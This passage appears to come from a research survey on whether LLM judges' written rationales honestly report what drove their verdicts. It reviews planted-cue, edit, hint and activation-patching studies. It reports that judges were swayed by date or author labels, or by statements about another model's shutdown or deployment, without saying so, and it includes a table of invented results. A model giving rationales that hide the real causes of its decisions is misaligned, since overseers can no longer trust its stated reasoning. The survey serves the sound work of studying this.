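Requesting the verdict immediately after the edit prevents a written correction, but the judge can still compare the edited claim with the answers internally. It is better to edit a judgment, such as whether completeness matters more than brevity, than a fact the judge can check, such as whether B calls yeast a mineral. For example, the experimenter can change "B's extra detail is worth the length" to "B's extra detail is not worth the length" without giving the judge anything to correct.

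The same experiments cast doubt on paraphrase as a control. Von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the reasoning up to the interruption and checked that the meaning was unchanged. The paraphrase reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the false facts. It had removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check". The models continued in the more confident style, and three of them wrote about 60% less than before. A paraphrase of a critique should therefore keep its hedges. Changing "B seems slightly more accurate" to "B is more accurate" makes the claim stronger.

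### Controls for an edit test on a judge

An experimenter could test a judge that writes its critique before its verdict as follows:

1. Record the verdicts when the judge continues from its own unedited critique, and again when it has no critique. The unedited critique shows how much the procedure itself disturbs the verdict. The missing critique shows how often the judge would have chosen the same answer anyway.
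2. Remove stated verdicts from every version, including the controls.
3. Reverse the reasons, preferably in words that the judge wrote itself.
4. Run a paraphrase that keeps the hedges, and a neutral filler of the same length. *Why2Speak* (2026), on models that decide whether to intervene, used filler in this way to separate dependence on the content of the reasoning from dependence on having some text there.
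5. For some of the pairs, vary the reasons and the stated verdict separately, as Garcia did.
6. Let the judge continue after the edit, and sort its responses into those that follow the new reasons, those that openly correct them and those that ignore them.

The third step matters because, as Macar and colleagues found, text written by a person often reads as out of place and has little effect. Yuan and colleagues' design can produce more natural text. The experimenter adds an instruction to prefer short answers, lets the judge write a critique that favours A for its brevity, and then pastes that critique under the original instructions. The judge wrote the whole critique, and neither answer contradicts it.

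Here are invented results for 100 pairs in which the judge originally chose B.

| Critique that the judge continues from | Verdicts that change to A |
|---|---|
| Original, with the stated verdict removed | 3 |
| Paraphrase | 8 |
| Neutral filler | 25 |
| Reversed reasons, no stated verdict | 45 |
| Reversed reasons, "so B is better" | 15 |
| Original reasons, "so A is better" | 60 |

The reversed reasons changed 37 more verdicts than the paraphrase did, so this judge's verdicts depend considerably on its reasons. They depend even more on the stated verdict. An experimenter who forgot to remove "so B is better" would have seen only 15 changes and might have concluded that the critiques had little effect. If the judge openly corrected the new reasons in 30 of the 55 cases where the reversal did not change the verdict, then it may have ignored the text in at most 25.

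Most of these controls require a model that will continue from text the experimenter has altered. Han and colleagues tested only open models in their main experiment, partly because some companies block changes to their models' reasoning. When they put the planted argument in an ordinary message instead, models often treated it as something the user had written. A judge given its edited critique this way may treat it as someone else's opinion, which would make the experiment closer to a transfer test.

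## Checks against causes that are planted or measured inside the model

Suppose a judge's written reason for choosing answer B is B's accuracy. A reader can check whether that reason predicts the judge's verdicts, and an experimenter can edit the reason and see whether the verdict changes. But neither knows what influenced the judge, so they can't compare the stated reason with the actual cause. An experimenter needs some cases with at least one known cause to test whether rationales describe causes accurately.

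A planted-cue test adds a cue to the judge's prompt to see whether the verdict changes. In most of the studies below, the experimenter leaves the answers unchanged and puts the cue elsewhere in the prompt, such as in a label giving an answer's date. If adding the label changes the verdict, and the judge's verdicts are stable when the prompt stays the same, the label caused the change, and a complete rationale would mention it.

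Comparing two runs identifies what changed the verdict, but not everything that led to either verdict. If the judge chooses B under both labels, the label probably made no difference, and a rationale that omits it may be accurate.

### Labels about who wrote an answer and when

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the prompt included a made-up label for each text, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)." The labels were of six kinds: source (human, expert, language model or unknown), date (1950 or 2025), and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The researchers then swapped the two labels and ran the judge again.

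The table shows the story results for two of these families. "Shift" is how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first story when the labels favoured it than when they favoured the second. Labels favoured a story by presenting it as newer or as the work of an educated author. "Mentioned" is the share of rationales that referred to the label.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
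|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The paper defines the shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but its tables report a net difference. If 40 verdicts move towards the newer label and 10 move away from it, the tables show 30 even though 50 verdicts flipped. The figures above are therefore minimums, and the small shifts for gender, between −6 and +4, could hide flips that cancelled out.

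The largest shifts, even as minimums, leave little doubt that the rationales omitted a cause. Swapping the education labels changed Qwen's verdict on at least 74 of the 100 pairs, so at least 148 of its 200 verdicts depended on the labels. Only about 26 of its 200 rationales mentioned education. Even if all 26 were for those 148 verdicts, 82% of the rationales that should have mentioned education did not.

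Two judges mentioned labels much more often on the factual questions. Qwen referred to education in 76% of its rationales and to the date in 57%, while Gemma did so in 58% and 46%. These averages don't show whether the judges mentioned a label in the cases where it changed the verdict. Qwen also mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its rationales on factual questions, though its net shift was only −3, so a mention is weak evidence that a factor mattered.

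Some of the labels are arguably informative. An answer from 1950 may be out of date, and GPT-4o's 18-point preference for answers by an "expert" over those from an unknown source may be reasonable for a factual question. But a judge with a good reason to use the label should also mention it, and GPT-4o never did.

The prompt required the choice first and a brief reason second, so these rationales could not have influenced the verdicts. The six judges are 2024 and 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

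*The Silent Judge*, an earlier paper by Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani (2025), reported much the same pattern. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs from each of the same two datasets, with source and date labels attached. Both judges preferred texts labelled as new, and ranked sources in the order expert, other human, language model, unknown. Their rationales almost never mentioned the labels. The two papers share three authors, both datasets and one judge, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

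### Telling the judge what its verdict will do

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) also changed the prompt, by telling judges what would happen to the model they were grading. Each of three judges labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four versions of the prompt, giving 18,240 judgments. One version mentioned no consequences. The other three said that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

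The responses ranged from clearly safe to openly harmful. The largest shifts were on subtly harmful ones, such as an explanation of which household chemicals react together without the safety warnings. The table shows results for the subtly harmful responses to HarmBench prompts.

| Judge | Called unsafe, no consequences stated | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
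| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |

The abstract links the largest shift, 9.8 points, to the threats of retraining and shutdown, but that shift occurred when the prompt promised deployment. Gupta and colleagues had predicted that this promise would make judges stricter, since approving a harmful model would then do more damage. The result is hard to explain as reluctance to harm the other model. None of the four prompts added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so part of the shift could come from adding any sentence at all.

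The 9.8-point figure is also less reliable than the others in its column. DeepSeek-R1 generated text with some randomness, while the other two judges were set to be deterministic, and the shift is about 15 of 150 responses. The agreement among all three judges in the table is better evidence.

The researchers also report that 58 of 72 comparisons showed leniency, with a probability below 0.001 of this happening by chance. However, they counted comparisons with no change as lenient. In some of these, the judge could not have become more lenient because it already called none of the responses unsafe.

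DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before its verdict, so the researchers searched that reasoning for words about retraining, shutdown, deployment or stakes in general. They found none in 4,560 judgments. The search covered only one judge and could have missed paraphrases, but it is unlikely to have missed many open discussions of the consequences.

### Swapping labels on equal texts

Tapwal and colleagues made the texts as equal as they could. In most of their experiments, one language model wrote two paraphrases with the same content, and five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters each compared them. The labels attributed one paraphrase to a language model and the other to an older method that extracts sentences from the source.

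| Condition | What the judge sees with the two texts |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | The labels as first assigned |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | A credible-looking badge with no information |
| Reveal-After | The swapped labels, then the original ones |

Without labels, judges that gave only a verdict almost never declared a tie, even though the texts were equivalent. In the Reveal-After condition, these judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. Judges that wrote notes and locked them before scoring changed their verdicts only 5% to 22% of the time. Some of the changes may have occurred because the judges were asked a second time, since no condition repeats the question with the same labels.

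Another result is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for one label. For each judge, the researchers calculated the share of the total movement in verdicts that went towards the text the labels favoured. For judges that gave only a verdict, this share was 100% under Truth and about zero under Flip. But one model wrote both paraphrases, so the "true" labels were as arbitrary as the swapped ones, and a judge that followed the labels should have moved towards the favoured text in both conditions. Because the measure is only a share, 100% could also describe a very small change.

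The researchers also compared explanations for verdicts that stayed the same, and report that the labels still changed the wording a great deal. The average distance between explanations was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the paper's formula, distances this large mean that the numerical representations of the two texts point in largely opposite directions, which would be surprising for two explanations of the same comparison. The same measure gave 0.08 to 0.28 in the paper's other experiments, so the higher figures need checking.

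One of those other experiments resembles the bread example. The researchers padded one summary with redundant text. When the judges gave their verdicts directly, 4% to 11% of the verdicts moved towards the padded summary. Asking the judges to first consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency raised this to 9% to 14%, and locking the notes reduced it to 2% or less. A list of respectable criteria may have given the judges more ways to justify a preference for length.

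Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only summaries, reported no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and used measures that depend on the program scoring the explanations. They regard stability under changed labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. For example, a judge could ignore every label and always choose the longer answer, yet give accuracy as its reason.

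### A reader can recover the verdict without the cue

A rationale that omits the cue can still pass a rationale-only test. Suppose a judge compares two equally good answers about bread, each labelled with a date.

| Labels | Verdict | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| A from 1950, B from 2025 | B | "B explains fermentation more clearly." |
| A from 2025, B from 1950 | A | "A explains fermentation more clearly." |

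A reader who sees only the rationales will name both verdicts correctly. If the experimenter runs 100 pairs this way and the labels determine the verdicts in 30 of them, the reader can still name all 200 verdicts correctly.

The same data can also serve as a new-case test. The experimenter shows a reader the first verdict and its rationale, then asks which answer the judge will choose after the labels are swapped. A reader who believes the rationale will expect the same answer to win, and will be wrong on the 30 pairs where the labels determined the verdict.

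None of the four cue studies appears to have had a reader predict verdicts from the rationales it collected. *PRIMEAPE* did have readers, but its judges wrote no rationales when the researchers swapped the answers. The claim that judges' rationales can be highly predictive and still omit a known cause is therefore an inference from separate experiments. Testing it would take little extra work, because the rationales from the cue studies already exist and only readers are needed.

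### Can reasoning be faithful if it omits a hint?

In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava argued that researchers had drawn overly strong conclusions from experiments like these. They consider reasoning that omits a hint incomplete, but not necessarily unfaithful, because any written reasoning compresses a large computation into a few sentences. They also note that an explanation could let an observer reproduce a prediction without mentioning the hint.

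Zaman and Srivastava tested models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. They added one of three hints favouring an answer the model had not originally given: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking the suggested option. When three small models switched to the hinted answer, their reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of cases.

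Researchers first checked whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and the rate reached 60%. In another test, they trained a model to forget one reasoning step at a time and then had it answer without writing any reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting at least one of the steps changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

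Next, they sampled many pieces of reasoning for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples would mention the hint. With the professor's opinion as the hint, this chance reached almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B at $k = 16$. They take this as a sign that the model often used the hint without having room to mention it. But if every sample were equally likely to mention the hint, a 13% chance per sample would be enough to produce this result, because $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. An overseer normally reads only one rationale. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and for all three the rate hardly rose with the metadata or black-square hints.

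Finally, they separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. In the notation used for judges, let $x$ be the case and $x_h$ the same case with a hint. Let $r$ and $r_h$ be the reasoning the model wrote for each, and $p$ the probability of the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x_h, r) - p(x, r)\big], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x, r_h) - p(x, r)\big].$$

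To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter takes reasoning written with the hint and pastes it under a question without the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the pasted reasoning raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though it did not mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for the metadata hint, and generally smaller for the black squares.

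These results are good evidence against the claim that such reasoning never affects the answer. One weakness is that the language model that decided whether the reasoning mentioned a hint had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first set of tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

However, the dots and the indirect effect test whether the answer depends on the text, and an answer can depend on text that is wrong about its causes. Leaving out the hint is a serious omission to someone who wants to know whether the answer depended on it, even if the rest of the reasoning is accurate.

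For judges, the argument also depends on when they write the rationale. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, the reason came after the verdict, so the label could not have influenced the verdict through it. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in *Context Over Content* came before the verdict and could have influenced it. An experimenter could test whether it did by pasting the reasoning written under the promise of deployment into the neutral prompt.

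Swapped labels can also help separate an incomplete rationale from a false one. Suppose the judge chooses B because it is "more complete", then chooses A after the swap because it is "more concise". Both statements may be true, and the labels may have changed how much weight the judge gave each quality. The rationales would then be incomplete, but the reasons in them could still be real. If the judge instead says that B is clearer and, after the swap, that A is clearer, at least one statement is false, because the texts have not changed. Sorting the rationales in the cue studies this way would answer Zaman and Srivastava's objection better than counting mentions.

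### Copying activations between two runs

Planted cues only reveal causes that the experimenter thought to plant. Researchers with access to a judge's internals can also intervene on its computation. At each layer, a language model represents the text as lists of numbers called activations, which the next layer uses. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run to another. Mukherjee and Sitaram applied it to judges as follows:

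1. Run the judge on a pair of answers and record its verdict.
2. Run it again with the answers in the opposite order, and save the activations from the point where it is about to give its verdict.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the activations at one layer with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Check whether the verdict changes.

A judge that consistently prefers the same answer will choose "A" in one order and "B" in the other. If copying a layer's activations from one order's run into the other's changes the verdict from "A" to "B", that layer already contains enough information to determine the verdict.

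For the median judge, the earliest layer at which patching usually worked was 58% of the way through the network, or around layer 23 in a 40-layer model. The researchers could not read the verdict directly from the activations until about 91% of the way through, or layer 36. Patching worked at an earlier layer than reading in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. These positions are approximate, because the researchers tested ten depths with 8 to 12 pairs per judge. When judges scored a single answer, the decision formed much later, in the last tenth of the network.

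The 58% measures depth in the network, not position in the text, so it doesn't show that judges decide before they write. The measurement is taken at the verdict, when a judge that writes its critique first has already written it. A judge that bases its verdict on its critique could read the critique at that point and form its decision halfway through the layers. To detect a decision made before the critique, the experimenter would have to copy activations from just before the critique's first word.

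One figure in the paper's appendix is closer to this question. A table gives about 0.80 for "CoT pre-commit", which appears to be the share of cases in which the judge had settled on a verdict before writing its reasoning. If so, the hidden-decision pattern would be common in these judges, but the table doesn't explain how this was measured, so the figure doesn't settle the question.

The same methods can test for particular biases. Attention heads are components that move information between parts of the text. Disabling the heads most responsible for position bias reduced that bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Removing a pattern of activations associated with length changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection.

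An experimenter could use this on the bread verdict without editing either answer. If removing the length pattern stops the judge from preferring B, length probably contributed to the choice, regardless of the reasons in the critique. Longer answers are often more complete, though, so removing the pattern may also remove some information about completeness.

A popular shortcut estimates how much each component matters from its direct contribution to the output, without disabling anything. It would be a poor substitute for these interventions, because its rankings had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effects of disabling the components. The correlation was low because most of the biased influence passed through other components first.

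### Information that is present, influential or used

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims about information inside a judge:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Did they show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can decode it | A classifier predicts it from the activations | Yes |
| It can influence the verdict | Changing the activations changes the verdict | Yes |
| The judge used it for this verdict | Evidence that it contributed to the judge's own decision | No |

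For the first claim, they trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of 50 judges to predict which answer people had preferred. On a benchmark that makes the worse answer look better, the judges' verdicts matched the human preference only 46% of the time, while the probes matched it 85% of the time. The probes still matched it 69% of the time after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 51%.

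A probe can find information that a judge does not use, so Mukherjee and Sitaram avoid saying that the judges knew the right answer and gave the wrong one. There was also almost no correlation (0.06) between the earliest point at which patching could change a judge's verdict and how much the probe improved on that verdict.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) gives another example of decoding. Four judges of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters wrote brief reasoning and a confidence score, then chose between two answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% to 50% of the choices on one benchmark. A probe on the activations from just before the original verdict partly predicted which choices would change. Given one pair of answers whose verdict would flip and one whose verdict would not, the probe gave the first pair a higher risk score 62% to 85% of the time, depending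 on the judge.

The probe predicted flips better than a combination of the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of its two possible verdicts, the difference in the answers' lengths and the judge's choice. The comparison did not include a reader of the judge's reasoning, so it doesn't show that the activations contained signs of a coming flip that were missing from the text. Shaik and colleagues say that predicting a flip doesn't show that the judge used the information the probe detected.

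### What internal measurements cannot name

Text-based tests rely on what the judge wrote, so a fluent but false rationale can distort their results. Interventions on activations avoid this problem. They can reveal a length bias that no critique mentions, and they work even when the judge writes its rationale after the verdict.

Copying a whole set of activations from one run to another can show that they contain enough to determine the verdict, but not what they represent. They may represent accuracy, length, position or some mixture that has no ordinary name. To study length, Mukherjee and Sitaram first had to train a probe to recognise it. So the experimenter still has to suspect a cause before looking for it, much as with planted cues. The experimenter also needs access to the model's weights, which rules out most of the leading commercial judges.

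Confirming a stated reason is harder than exposing a bias. To check whether a judge chose answer B because it "gives the more accurate account of fermentation", an experimenter would need to find a pattern of activations that represents accuracy rather than fluency, completeness or confidence. That would take many pairs of answers in which accuracy varies separately from those other qualities. A good new-case test needs the same kind of pairs.
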